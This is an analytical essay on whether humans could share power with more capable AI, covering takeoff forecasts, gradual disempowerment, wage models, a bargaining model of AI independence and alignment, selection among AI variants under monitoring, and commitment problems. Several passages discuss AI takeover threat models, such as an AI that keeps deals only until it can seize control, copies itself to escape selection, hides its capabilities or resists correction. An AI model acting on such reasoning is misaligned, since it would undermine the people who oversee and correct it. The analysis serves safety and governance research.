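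The trend is more certain than the individual horizons. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), the pseudonymous LessWrong writer ErnestScribbler accounted for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. The horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time changed by less than 10%. An error that doubles every horizon does not affect the doubling time. The doubling time could still be wrong if METR gave the harder tasks to more skilled people, which ErnestScribbler could not check. METR has since added longer and more open-ended tasks, but Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, also describe those capabilities as getting harder to measure.

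### Whether AI could skip parity

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom classifies takeoffs by the time between human-level AI and superintelligence. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) summarises his categories as slow (decades to centuries), moderate (months to years) and fast (minutes to days). A fast takeoff would leave no time to negotiate.

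In a 2008 essay, Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, gave a reason to expect AI to jump past human ability. All human brains share much the same design, so the gap between a dull person and Einstein, which looks enormous to people, is tiny on a scale that also includes chimpanzees and possible machines. An AI system moving up that scale could pass through the whole human range before anyone realised it had reached human level.

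Test scores are more consistent with AI passing humans quickly than with a sudden jump. MacAskill and Moorhouse report that AI went from random guessing on a set of doctoral-level science questions in July 2023 to beating experts by January 2025. Those eighteen months are a short time for such a change, but far longer than the minutes to days Bostrom describes. MacAskill and Moorhouse also note that short questions are a weak guide to research ability. Forethought suggests a theoretical ceiling on the pace of progress of about a hundred times the recent rate, at which the effective compute used in training would double every day or so. If AI's strength could double no faster than that, it would need at least about two days to go from half to twice human strength.

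Physical experiments are another obstacle to a fast takeoff. *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, a paper of November 2026, compares an intelligent agent with a random one at making discoveries. When the remaining discoveries are easy, the random agent also finds them quickly, and the intelligent agent is only 1.8 times as fast. Intelligence gives a large advantage when there are many possible hypotheses and the evidence is noisy, but then the agent has to run many tests, and physical tests take time. Anyone who expects a fast takeoff through new physical technology has to explain how the tests could be finished quickly enough. The argument is good for physical technology, but it doesn't cover an AI system that gains power by hacking or persuasion, which would require no new physics or chemistry.

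A jump matters most if it produces a decisive strategic advantage. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) uses the term for a lead that its holder can keep indefinitely and turn into lasting global advantage. It cites Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, who thinks that a lead of mere months could be decisive in a rapid intelligence explosion, even against countries with nuclear weapons. A party six months ahead is about 1.4 times as strong as its rival if strength doubles every 12 months, and 64 times as strong if it doubles every month. Aschenbrenner has rival states in mind, but the same arithmetic applies to an AI system that gets ahead of the people trying to contain it. A decisive advantage therefore depends on how fast progress is compared with the time the other side needs to catch up or defend itself, and it could arise even if takeoff takes longer than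 minutes or days.

### A short period of parity

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, expects a takeoff that is quick but not instantaneous. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) reports that the group estimates 1.5 years, at full speed, between AI that fully automates software engineering and AI that dominates top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Both milestones concern ability, so the estimate does not directly show when AI would match humans in power.

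Earlier specialists expected a much longer gap. *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2025) reports a survey from the early 2010s. The median respondent gave a 10% chance that machines would greatly surpass every human in most professions within two years of human-level AI, and a 75% chance within 30 years. Among the 100 leading researchers in the sample, the medians were 5% and 50%. These guesses predate modern language models and deserve little weight now.

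Gradualists argue that AI will speed up research slightly, then modestly, then dramatically. If companies release each improvement before making the next, people will see the change coming and have years to respond. But *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* points out that the acceleration could happen inside AI laboratories, out of public view.

AI may already be speeding up its own development. After an 11-week investigation at Anthropic, METR reported in November 2026 that scores on the company's internal capability index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI, specifically to unreleased models, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026). Human researchers still controlled the process. Outsiders learned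 of the acceleration only because the company let METR investigate, and the published findings were heavily redacted.

The figure of 1.9 is one company's rate on one index, and the cause of the acceleration is still disputed. The economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano found that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of it. Whatever the cause, a steady doubling time may be a poor guide to the next few years.

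### Influence that fades without a contest

Humans could also lose their share of power without AI systems trying to take it. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that economies, cultures and states serve people reasonably well partly because they need people to run. People can vote, strike and boycott, but most of their influence comes from being workers, customers and citizens. If AI replaces them in those roles, they lose that influence, even if every AI system does what its owner wants.

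In the United States, labour receives about 60% of national income, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of output. Firms that let AI make their decisions would outcompete firms that insist on human approval. People would have less reason to learn skills that AI is about to acquire, which would make them even easier to replace. States funded by taxes on AI profits would have little incentive to represent citizens whose labour they no longer taxed. AI could also give governments far more influence over culture, which would make it harder for people to organise. One institution could not easily rescue another, because companies that profited from replacing people would use their wealth to influence politics and public opinion.

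Kulveit and colleagues separate relative disempowerment, in which people stay rich but control a shrinking part of the economy, from absolute disempowerment, in which AI bids up the price of land, energy and materials until people struggle to afford necessities. Relative disempowerment would be easy to miss. If the part of the economy directed by people grew by 3% a year, while the part directed by AI started at a tenth of that size and grew by 30% a year, the AI part would catch up after about ten years and be ten times as large after twenty. The human part would have grown by 80% over those twenty years, so people would not have become poorer in any year.

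The mechanisms are plausible, but the paper doesn't estimate how fast they would work, and all of them depend on people failing to respond. Voters could tax AI and share out the proceeds, or reserve certain decisions for humans, while they still had the power to do so, but they might have little reason to act while incomes were rising. This kind of drift could happen even if AI's abilities changed much faster.

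### A long human lead

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect people to stay in charge for decades, which would rule out a period of rough parity any time soon. They compare AI to electricity and argue that inventing a method, turning it into useful products and getting organisations to change how they work are separate steps. The last step can go only as fast as people and institutions change, which is especially slow where mistakes are dangerous. They expect more and more of people's work to consist of directing and checking AI.

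Records from inside AI companies offer some support. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), the technology writer Ramez Naam compares METR's horizons with success on real research work. At Google, AI systems succeeded 80% of the time only on tasks of about nine minutes. At OpenAI, the figure was about 16 minutes after an adjustment for ambiguous instructions and faulty tools. Estimates based on METR's benchmark were 41 times as long for Google and 33 times as long for OpenAI. The gap exists partly because real work is messier, and partly because METR times generally skilled programmers, while an expert can finish some benchmark tasks up to ten times as fast.

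A thirty-three-fold gap like this would delay parity by about 20 months, or five doublings at four months each, but wouldn't make it last longer. Parity would last longer only if growth were slower, and Naam argues that it is, because the length of task that AI could reliably do at OpenAI grew far more slowly between June and October than the forecasts implied. But four months is a short time to judge a trend, and OpenAI's other figures look better. Between March and October, its agents' success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks that take four to eight hours.

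The comparison with electricity also fits some organisations better than others. A hospital may take years to trust a new system, but an AI company can use its own tools immediately. In October, the median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day at list prices, 62% more than in September. The research loop could therefore run fast inside a few companies while the rest of society changed slowly. Narayanan and Kapoor's view is more persuasive about power than about ability, because power depends on those slower institutions.

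### Factories, robots and missing skills

Physical industry is the best reason to think that AI's power would lag behind its ability. A new chip factory takes years to build, and robotics has advanced relatively slowly compared with other areas of AI. In 2025, MacAskill and Moorhouse compared the dexterity of general-purpose robots to that of an extremely drunk person. Because people would have to help build the first good robots, MacAskill and Moorhouse expect industrial growth to start gradually and speed up later. If AI's physical strength relative to humans doubled once a year, it would take two years to go from half of human strength to twice (see the table above), even if AI surpassed every human scientist within a few months.

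This industrial lag doesn't guarantee that people would stay evenly matched with AI for two years. AI systems could design the robots and manage the human workers who build them, so they might depend on human labor without needing people's consent in any strong sense. They might also take over existing factories and weapons, or already be running them with permission. The lag is good evidence against AI systems building a superior economy overnight, but much weaker evidence against their seizing the existing one.

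If AI's abilities are uneven, the balance between humans and AI could look stable for years and then end with a single product release. Suppose that running a country's defences takes ten skills, and AI is superhuman at nine of them but can't do the tenth. The people who supply the tenth skill are indispensable, and the leverage this would give them is a large part of the case for sharing power. An ordinary improvement in AI's ability at that one skill would make them dispensable, even without a jump in any overall measure of AI's ability.

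### The pace of thought

Even if humans and AI were equally strong, AI might act much faster. *Control Inversion* (2025), an essay by Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on risks from AI, argues that superintelligent AI would take power away from people instead of adding to it. It gives the example of a human chief executive who lives at one fiftieth of the speed of the company. While the executive sleeps for eight hours, the company gets through 400 hours, or ten ordinary working weeks. In Clark's retelling (*Import AI 435*, 2025), the staff mean well but can't keep waiting for answers, so they work around the executive and gradually take over the decisions, though the executive keeps the title.

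At that ratio, AI systems would have the equivalent of 33 years to prepare during an eight-month period of parity, while people would have only those eight months to settle terms with them. MacAskill and Moorhouse consider a milder case, in which the events of the last century happen ten times as fast. The Cuban missile crisis would last 31 hours, and President Kennedy would have 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum. His brother Robert later wrote that if they had had to decide within 24 hours, they would have chosen a different and much riskier course.

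The factor of 50 is an assumption in Aguirre's story, and people could use fast AI advisers of their own. Slow decision-makers already hold power over faster ones. Shareholders can dismiss a chief executive even if they meet only once a year, and a supreme court can take months to strike down what a government did in an afternoon. They can do this because they decide only a few large questions and other people enforce their decisions. Aguirre's executive might keep control in the same way, by giving up the daily decisions but holding on to the company's bank account. That would work only while the company needed the money and couldn't get it elsewhere.

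## What would give humans a share once AI is more capable

Aguirre's chief executive keeps some control only while the company needs money that it can't get elsewhere. Humanity may be in a similar position, with labour, factories and legal authority instead of money. Mohseni concludes that mutual need can protect people for a while. Once AI systems can do without people, humanity's share depends on how much damage people can threaten or how much the AI cares about them. Many people hope that AI systems will always need something people supply, and so will always give them a good deal. Mohseni calls this a hope for mutualism, the biologists' term for a relationship that leaves both species better off than they would be alone.

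### Comparative advantage

The economics writer Noah Smith (2024) argued in *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI* that comparative advantage could keep most people in well-paid jobs even if AI were better than them at everything. A worker has a comparative advantage in the task they do best relative to the other things they could be doing. In one of his examples, a venture capitalist types faster than his secretary but still employs the secretary, because every hour he spends typing is an hour he can't spend on deals.

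The same reasoning applies to AI if computing power is scarce. Suppose a certain amount of compute can produce $1,000 of value by seeing a patient or $2,000 by doing electrical engineering, while a human doctor produces $200 by seeing the patient. The AI is five times as good a doctor, but using it as one would mean giving up $2,000 to gain $1,000, so the human gets the job. In a society that AI had made extremely rich, the job might also pay very well.

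This only works if something limits AI without limiting people. Compute does, because human brains don't run on it, but people need energy for food, heating and nearly everything they buy. If companies could turn any amount of energy into more compute, they might bid up energy prices until people couldn't afford to live. Smith raises this exception himself, but he doubts that energy is the main constraint, since the cost of a chip factory doubles about every four years while energy prices have hardly changed. When he reposted *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI* in 2026, he called for some legal limit on how much energy and land data centres can take. The essay also assumes that people own the AI and receive its profits, and he worries that this could stop being true.

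Comparative advantage guarantees that people will be relatively good at some kind of work, but not that that work will pay enough to live on. *On comparative advantage and AGI*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, compares people to horses, which still have a role in entertainment but are far fewer than before the car. *I Don't See How Comparative Advantage Applies*, a reply to Smith, argues that the theory rests on simplifying assumptions that fail when circumstances change too much.

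Having a job also gives people much less power than being indispensable does. The secretary earns a wage but can't dictate terms to an employer who could do the typing himself and lose only a few deals. The economist Erik Brynjolfsson goes further in a 2022 essay that Mohseni quotes, arguing that where AI complements people, they remain indispensable and so keep their bargaining power in politics as well as at work. If he is right, complementarity could support shared power, but only if it lasts once AI can do everything people do.

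### Wages after full automation

Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, model an economy in which machines take over harder and harder tasks. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, here means AI that can do every task people can.) Automation raises wages by making the economy more productive, but lowers them by crowding people into fewer tasks, and this second effect eventually outweighs the first. In one illustration, where the economy has ten times as much capital as labour, wages climb until machines can do about 80% of tasks, then fall by about 85% by the time machines can do 91%. Workers in such an economy could see their pay rise for years and have little warning before it collapsed.

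In the long run, wages depend on whether people always have something left to do. If human abilities have an upper limit, machines eventually reach it, and people earn only what a machine doing the same work would earn. If there are always harder tasks and machines take them over slowly enough, wages can rise forever. In a simulation where full automation takes five years, wages collapse after about three. In another, AI quickly takes over most work but leaves a long tail of harder tasks. Wages again collapse, but they begin to recover around the ninth year, once enough capital has accumulated to make labour scarce again.

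A fixed supply of land or minerals makes the outlook worse, because it limits how much capital the economy can accumulate. Wages then eventually fall to the return on capital, even if some tasks always remain for people. A society could keep wages up by reserving certain jobs, such as judge or priest, for humans. Korinek and Suh find that enough of these "nostalgic jobs" could keep wages growing even when machines could do everything. But humans would already need the power to enforce the reservation, so it can't be the source of that power.

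In *We Won't be Missed*, Restrepo (2025) explains why comparative advantage would not keep people essential. If AI did all the engineering and people did all the medicine, the economy would have more and more engineering as compute grew, but the same amount of medicine. If growth needed both, it would be worth using some of the compute for medicine, even if AI's comparative advantage were in engineering. AI would therefore end up doing some of every kind of work that growth requires. People might keep work that growth can do without, such as live performance or hospitality, but they couldn't earn more than it would cost to have AI do it. Since compute would keep growing and the number of people would not grow with it, labour's share of national income would approach zero.

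People would not necessarily be poorer. Restrepo shows that total wages would be at least as high as before AGI, because people could always set up a zone without AI and work as they used to. But he compares wages with those in an economy that uses no compute at all, and the proof fails if people in the zone must compete with AI for land or energy. His result is compatible with the wage collapse in Korinek and Suh, because wages there fall from a peak reached while automation is still incomplete.

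The fall in labour's share of income matters more for sharing power than the level of wages does. In Restrepo's simplest case, where growth needs every kind of work, labour's final share of income is exactly the share of output that would disappear if everyone stopped working. Today a general strike would cut output by far more than labour's share, because most machines are useless without people to run them. In his AGI economy, a strike would hardly reduce output, even though people could be richer than ever.

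This result concerns the long run and has no date. Restrepo cites estimates that all the world's computers together perform about 10^21 operations a second and that one human brain performs 10^16 to 10^18. Eight billion brains would therefore have at least 80,000 times the computers' capacity, although better algorithms might do a person's job with far less computation than a brain uses. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) adds that if physical work stays much harder to automate than thinking, people could keep a positive share of income however much compute there is. The paper leaves others to measure how much harder physical work is to automate, so it does not show that human labour will stay valuable.

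### What an indifferent AI would pay for

Mohseni's model gives a precise condition for when being needed is enough for humans to keep a share. His paper is a single-author preprint. He used Anthropic's Claude to help with the mathematics, the literature review and the writing, and says he checked the arguments and proofs himself. The central result takes only a few lines of algebra, and its relevance depends more on the model's assumptions, most of which he states.

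He treats humanity and the AI systems in use as two parties dividing a fixed stock of resources. He uses "goals" to mean whatever an AI reliably acts as if it were pursuing, and makes no claim about its inner life.

| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| κ | Capability: how much the AI achieves towards its goal per unit of resources | Varies |
| θ | Independence: the fraction of its full productivity that the AI keeps without human cooperation | Varies |
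| x_h | The share of resources that gives people their pre-AI standard of living | 0.2 |
| x̄ | The share that keeps people and their institutions productive | 0.05 |
| γ | The cost people can impose on the AI if bargaining fails, as a fraction of its full output | 0 at first |

Before AI, people had all the resources. If AI makes the resources people hold five times as productive, they need only a fifth of all resources to live as well as before, so x_h = 0.2.

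Suppose the AI doesn't care about people. If it leaves them a share x and they cooperate, it works at full productivity with the remaining 1 − x. If it keeps everything and works without their cooperation, it gets only a fraction θ of its full output. It gains from cooperation only if 1 − x > θ, so the most it would give up is 1 − θ. If people can also impose a cost γ when talks fail, the AI gets only θ − γ without cooperation, and it would give up as much as 1 − θ + γ. People are better off than before AI only if their share exceeds x_h, so an indifferent AI can leave them better off only if x_h < 1 − θ + γ.

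In the example, giving people a fifth of the resources leaves the AI with 80% of full output. An AI that keeps 70% of its productivity without people (θ = 0.7) would accept this, but one that keeps 90% would refuse. If people can't destroy any of the AI's output, exchange can secure them that share only while θ is below 0.8. At full independence, where θ = 1, they must be able to destroy more than a fifth of what the AI could produce. The AI must also give people at least x̄ to keep their cooperation, but x̄ is only 5% here, so it doesn't change the limit.

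The condition does not depend on how capable the AI is. Making the AI a thousand times as capable multiplies what it gets with people and what it gets without them by the same factor, so its choice stays the same. A vastly superhuman AI would still have to give people a large share if it needed them badly enough. This supports the hope for mutualism and is a good reason to track what AI systems depend on as well as how capable they are.

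AI will probably become more independent of humans as it becomes more capable, though Mohseni assumes this instead of deriving it. Two developments would end AI's dependence on humans: AI that can do all human work, and robots that can run the whole supply chain for computing. He allows that the dependence need not end if new human tasks keep appearing, which they might. The lag in factories and robotics therefore gives humans leverage for as long as it lasts.

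Competition among AI systems would not replace that leverage, because it would not make them depend more on what people supply. If several systems competed for human partners, they would bid up the human share, but never beyond 1 − θ, the full value of what people supply, because at that point the winner would do as well alone. Systems that are copies of one model might not compete at all. People can also undercut one another, so the leverage belongs to whoever controls something the AI can't get elsewhere, and that may be a small group.

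### Why being needed may not pay well

Meeting the condition makes a good deal possible, but people might still get a bad one. In bargaining theory, each party can refuse any offer worse than its disagreement point, which is what it would have if the talks failed, but it isn't guaranteed what it had before the other party arrived. Suppose someone dams the river above a farm and offers the farmer a tenth of the water in return for work. If the alternative is no water, the farmer will accept. The deal is peaceful and both sides prefer it to no deal, yet the farmer is worse off than before the dam.

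People could be in the farmer's position if a breakdown in relations with AI would deprive them of land, energy or materials they now have. Mohseni uses δ for the fraction of their pre-AI welfare they would lose. To predict the deal, he uses a standard formula from the mathematician John Nash, in which the two sides choose the division that maximises the product of their gains over what each would have without a deal, with the gains weighted by bargaining power. Bargaining power includes advantages such as patience, speed and the ability to commit.

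With the values in the example and δ = 0.5, the formula gives people the following shares.

| Independence θ | Most the AI would give up | Share with equal bargaining power | Share if the AI has all the bargaining power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 36% | 8% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 24% | 8% |
| 0.7 | 30% | 17% | 8% |
| 0.9 | 10% | 9% | 8% |

People need 20%. With equal bargaining power, they get less than that once θ passes about 0.63, although a deal that benefits both sides is possible up to 0.8. If the AI has all the bargaining power, people get only the welfare they would have without a deal, which is half their former welfare. This is true even at θ = 0, where the AI would achieve nothing without them. If people would lose everything without a deal, the AI would still give them the 5% that keeps them productive, leaving them with only about 35% of their former welfare.

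In Mohseni's illustration, the AI's independence and bargaining power rise together. People stop gaining from exchange when θ reaches about 0.34, although a beneficial deal exists until θ reaches 0.67. He also solved the model for 16,384 combinations of parameters. A mutually beneficial deal existed in 62% of them even if the AI did not care about people at all, but bargaining led to such a deal in only 37%. These percentages depend on the parameter ranges he chose, so they are not probabilities.

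Bargaining power looks decisive in the table, but it is the hardest quantity to measure. An AI that thinks faster than people might negotiate better and still not be able to take nearly everything from them if it can't survive without them. People could refuse an insulting offer out of pride or principle, as they often do with one another. If the AI expected them to, it would have to offer more.

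### Threats and the balance of power

Once AI no longer needs people, people's only leverage is their ability to do damage. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) argue that negotiation works only when neither side can be sure of winning a conflict. Two countries with nuclear weapons can keep the peace because each could destroy the other. If one of them found a reliable way to win, the other would lose its protection. They expect that an AI with a strong drive to preserve itself would keep a deal with people only until it could take over.

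Its ecological examples concern need as well as fear. A predator with nothing else to eat would starve if it wiped out its prey. An invasive species that competes with a native one has no such reason to spare it, and the native species may decline or disappear. Bengio and colleagues think AI resembles the invasive species, because companies design it to do the work that people now do. They also note that people are causing a mass extinction without intending to, so an AI could do great harm without being hostile.

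These comparisons show how a strong party might behave, but not how likely an AI is to behave that way. Small countries can live safely beside much larger ones, and an AI with modest goals might prefer a reliable deal to a risky takeover. The argument that an AI would take over is strongest if it tries to maximise its chance of surviving, since it would have reason to eliminate even a remote possibility that people might switch it off. Bengio and colleagues conclude that people should not build superintelligent agents until they can make them safe by design. They propose building systems that explain the world without pursuing goals in it.

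In Mohseni's model, a threat weakens if the damage people can do stays the same while the AI's output grows. Suppose people can destroy five units of output. Then γ is 0.5 against an AI that could produce ten units, 0.2 against one that could produce 25, and 0.05 against one that could produce 100. In the example, 0.2 is already not enough at full independence. But the damage from some threats grows with the AI's output. If people could shut down every data centre, the AI would lose nearly everything however productive it had become. The threat would then fail only if the AI found a way around the shutdown or moved its work elsewhere.

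Mohseni recommends for this reason that people keep the ability to make the AI worse off. But he points out that a relationship based on this threat alone isn't mutualism, because the AI would be better off if people did not exist. It would have a motive to disarm them, unlike an AI that depended on their work. The threat must also be believable. If shutting down the data centres would cut off the hospitals and the food supply, people might not dare, and the AI might know that.

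### Mitochondria and draught horses

In biology, some partnerships between very unequal parties have lasted. Mitochondria, the structures that supply energy to most complex cells, descend from free-living bacteria and have been inside those cells for over a billion years. Mohseni argues that such a partnership lasts either because the stronger partner still needs the weaker one or because it controls the weaker one's reproduction. Most mitochondrial genes have moved to the cell's nucleus, so mitochondria survive partly under the host's control. A microbe called *Monocercomonoides* lost its mitochondria after acquiring another way to do an essential job they had performed.

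Draught horses suffered a similar fate. The United States lost most of its horses and mules after tractors and motor vehicles took over their work. Smith notes in *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI* that food for horses became cheaper, but the land for stables and the human time needed to look after them became more valuable for other purposes. By analogy, AI could make food cheap and people could still lose out if it had a more profitable use for the land they live on.

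But horses owned nothing, and they couldn't vote, sue or use weapons. People begin with all the property and public offices, and they can see the danger coming. The example is good evidence of what happens when a party's labour is no longer useful and it has no other protection, but much weaker evidence of what happens to a party that controls the law and the weapons.

Domestication is a third possibility. Cattle and dogs have become numerous by living with people, who decide how the animals live and breed. Humans who lived with AI on similar terms might be comfortable and numerous, but they wouldn't share power.

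### How much an AI would have to care

An AI that neither needs nor fears people will leave them a good share only if it cares what happens to them. Mohseni represents how much it cares with a number α, from 0 (indifferent to people) to 1 (concerned only with their welfare). The AI acts as if it were maximising (1 − α) times its own goal output plus α times human welfare.

Suppose the AI is fully independent and has all the bargaining power. It will give people more resources only if the gain in human welfare, weighted by α, exceeds the loss to its own goal, weighted by 1 − α. Per unit of resources, the loss is κ and the gain is u′(x), where x is the share people already have. The gain shrinks as people get richer. If x_h is the share that gives people their pre-AI standard of living, the AI must still be willing to give until they reach x_h. The smallest α that achieves this is α* = κ/(κ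 + u′(x_h)).

Under Mohseni's formula for human welfare, u′(x_h) is about 1.84 if human productivity rises fivefold. The table compares that case with one in which human productivity grows as fast as κ.

| Capability κ | α* if human productivity stays the same | Weight on human welfare relative to the AI's own goal | α* if human productivity grows in step | Share people then need |
|---|---|---|---|---|
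| 10 | 0.84 | 5 to 1 | 0.84 | 20% |
| 100 | 0.98 | 54 to 1 | 0.84 | 2% |
| 1,000 | 0.998 | 544 to 1 | 0.84 | 0.2% |

The α* values in the first column understate how quickly the requirement grows. When α* rises from 0.98 to 0.998, the AI must care ten times as much about people relative to everything else. Weaker bargaining by the AI would not help much, because under any bargaining rule the relationship is mutualistic only if α exceeds 0.76, 0.97 and 0.997 in the three rows.

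The exact numbers mean little because they depend on the units used to compare human welfare with the AI's goal. The trend matters more, and it suggests that imperfect alignment is dangerous. An AI might also care about a measurable proxy for human welfare, such as reported satisfaction, that tracks it only partly. In the middle row, an AI with α = 0.99 would care enough, but if its proxy captured only half of any change in human welfare, it would behave like an AI with α = 0.98 and fall just short.

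### Whether AI would always want more

The requirement approaches perfect alignment only if AI's goals are insatiable. Mohseni uses "insatiable" to mean that, as capability grows, an extra unit of resources becomes worth more and more to the AI compared with its worth to people who have just enough to live as well as before. This premise is partly plausible, because more resources help with almost any open-ended goal, but the rest is less certain. A more capable AI might get so much from its existing resources that an extra unit would be worth little to it. Or people might learn to do so much more with their own resources that their need for them shrank as fast as AI's use for them grew.

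Of his 16,384 cases, 42% require α of at least 0.9 if the value of the AI's goal rises with capability, and none do if it doesn't. About 63% need some alignment either way. The claim that people eventually need AI to care about them is therefore much more secure than the claim that it must care almost perfectly.

Mohseni doubts that human productivity could keep pace forever, since people need land, food and energy, and technology can reduce the amounts only up to a point. In the last row of the table, people would have to live as well as before on 0.2% of the resources. If civilisation spread across many planets, that 0.2% could be more than humanity has now, though the requirement sounds absurd on a single planet with fixed resources. Growth on that scale would mean that satisfying people took only a tiny share of the total, but an indifferent AI would still have no reason to do it.

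Matthew Barnett's *Consider granting AIs freedom*, a 2024 forum post that Mohseni discusses, makes the opposite argument, that an AI that no longer needs people also has less reason to harm them. It has no reason to coerce them for labour it doesn't need, and if its goals are limited, it can achieve them without taking what people have. Such an AI is near the upper end of Bales's Goldilocks zone, where AI gains little from controlling people.

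Mohseni accepts much of this. If the AI takes nothing from people when bargaining fails, δ is zero, and people keep their pre-AI standard of living even though the relationship has ended. They lose only if the AI wants things they have, and it could then get those things without attacking, by outbidding people for land and energy. Barnett's argument works for an AI with limited goals, and it shows that independence alone does not imply disaster. It fails for an AI with insatiable goals, because such an AI would have a use for everything people own.

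Even an AI with limited goals might not share power, since it could leave people comfortable while refusing to let them correct it. Mohseni considers people who value control over the AI as well as consumption, with weight c on control. If they use control to correct the AI with probability ρ, and the AI's goal is worth g to it on a scale from 0 to 1, people can end up better off than before AI only if α, which measures how much the AI cares about them, is at least ρg/(ρg + c). With c = 0.5 and g = 1, the requirement is about 0.17 if people would correct the AI a tenth of the time and 0.64 if they would do so nine tenths of the time. The requirement doesn't grow with the AI's capability, but it does grow with the effectiveness of oversight, because more effective oversight interferes more with the AI's goal.

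### Selection among AI variants

Companies make and copy many variants of their AI systems, so alignment must also survive competition among those variants. An AI that leaves people a share of its resources has less to grow with than one that keeps everything. Mohseni assumes variants spread in proportion to what they keep. If monitors catch a selfish variant with probability q and take away a fraction σ of its resources, it loses an average of σq of its resources. Selfish variants spread if that loss is smaller than the share aligned variants leave to people.

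Suppose aligned AI variants leave people a fifth of their resources and selfish variants leave them nothing. If monitors catch half the selfish variants and confiscate half the resources of those they catch, selfish variants lose 25% on average. That is more than aligned variants give up, so the selfish ones die out. If monitors catch only 30%, the average loss falls to 15%, and selfish variants take over. Retiring a selfish model or no longer using it has the same effect as confiscation, so developers and customers can also impose the penalty.

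Using AI systems as monitors creates another danger, because selfish variants may also spread among the monitors. If monitors would catch 80% of selfish variants when all the monitors were aligned, and still confiscated half the resources of those they caught, the tipping point would come when selfish variants made up 50% of the population. Below that share they would disappear, but above it too few aligned monitors would remain to stop them. Mohseni therefore recommends drawing monitors from outside the population they watch.

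A few generous AI systems couldn't make up for the rest indefinitely. Each system that cares about people benefits when another system supports them, so the most caring systems end up providing the support and grow more slowly than those that give nothing. In Mohseni's model, a single insufficiently aligned system with some resources of its own eventually brings the human share down to x_h or below. This decline could take a very long time if that system started small, and people could intervene in the meantime.

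Companies now decide which AI models to copy, and they can choose the ones that behave well. Mohseni cites Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich, who compare this to domestication rather than natural selection. He counts it as a sanction, so a company that reliably retired misaligned models would keep aligned ones in the majority. The company would have to spot the misaligned models, which may get harder if capable systems have reasons to hide what they can do. It would also have to keep control over which systems get copied. An AI system that could buy its own compute and copy itself would escape this kind of selection, as would one whose owner cared only about profit.

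## Whether a bargain could survive a fast shift in power

While people still control which AI systems get copied and how much compute those systems use, people could try to agree terms with them. But the terms would have to last after people had lost that control. Political scientists who study relations between states call this a commitment problem: a party whose power is growing cannot credibly promise to keep today's terms later. For example, a rising country can promise to respect its neighbour's borders today and have good reason to break the promise in twenty years. A commitment problem can lead two rational sides to fight even though both would do better with a deal.

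Applied to AI, "fighting" includes war, but also shutting AI systems down, halting their development, and an AI system's attempt to escape or seize control. In each case, one side gives up on agreement and uses its power while it can, despite the losses this causes. Even a halt that harms nobody deprives people of whatever the AI would have produced.

### Why rational sides fight

Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, starts from the puzzle of why wars happen when fighting destroys things and both sides should therefore prefer to settle. Suppose humans and AI systems both want resources with a total value of 1. Humans have a 60% chance of winning a fight, and the fight would destroy a fifth of the resources. Humans can expect 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48 from fighting, and the AI systems can expect 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32. These add up to 0.8, so a peaceful settlement leaves an extra 0.2 to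 share. Any division that gives humans between 0.48 and 0.68 is better for both sides than a fight.

Many explanations of war don't address this puzzle. A common one is that declining powers attack before their rivals get too strong. But a rising power doesn't want a war while it is still weak, so Fearon asks why it doesn't offer the declining power enough to keep the peace. He finds two reasons why rational leaders might fail to reach such a deal. They may be unable to commit to a settlement, or they may have reason to misrepresent what they know about their own strength.

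He also allows that some prizes may be impossible to divide, and control of an AI system's off switch might be one of them. Powell (2006) argues in *War as a Commitment Problem* that this is a commitment problem too. The two sides could avoid the damage of fighting by drawing lots for the prize, with odds that matched their chances in a fight, but the loser might then fight anyway.

In *The argument for near term human disempowerment through AI*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, one contributor argues that AI systems would compromise with humans, because rational, well-informed parties who can negotiate usually lose more from war than from trade. That is a good reason to expect most disputes to end peacefully. But two well-informed parties can still fail to agree if one will soon be strong enough to break the agreement.

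### A case with two periods

Suppose humans and AI divide a prize worth 1 in each of two periods. A fight in the first period settles who gets both prizes. Each side loses c in any fight. Humans would win a fight with probability 0.9 in the first period but only 0.1 in the second.

Fighting now is worth 0.9 × 2 − c, or 1.8 − c, to humans. If they wait, the most the AI can give them today is the whole first prize. In the second period, the AI only has to offer them what they could get by fighting then, which is 0.1 − c. Waiting is therefore worth at most 1.1 − c. If c is 0.1, humans get 1.7 by fighting now and at most 1.0 by waiting.

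A generous AI couldn't credibly promise much more. It could get 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 by fighting in the second period, so humans can't rely on it to take less and can count on at most 0.2. Waiting is then worth 1.2, still far below 1.7. In this example, humans are sure to fight if the two sides' costs of fighting add up to less than 0.7.

Both sides would have preferred a deal that gave humans 0.9 of each prize, because humans would have had 1.8 in total instead of 1.7, and the AI 0.2 instead of 0.1. The deal fails because in the second period the AI would get 0.1 by keeping it and could get 0.8 by fighting. The AI may sincerely intend to keep the deal when it agrees to it, but humans have to judge what it will do later.

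If humans' chance of winning a fight is 0.5 now and 0.4 later, fighting is worth only 0.9 to them. The AI could give them 0.7 of the first prize and 0.3 of the second. Each side would then get 1.0, more than the 0.9 it could expect from fighting, and neither would gain by breaking the deal in the second period.

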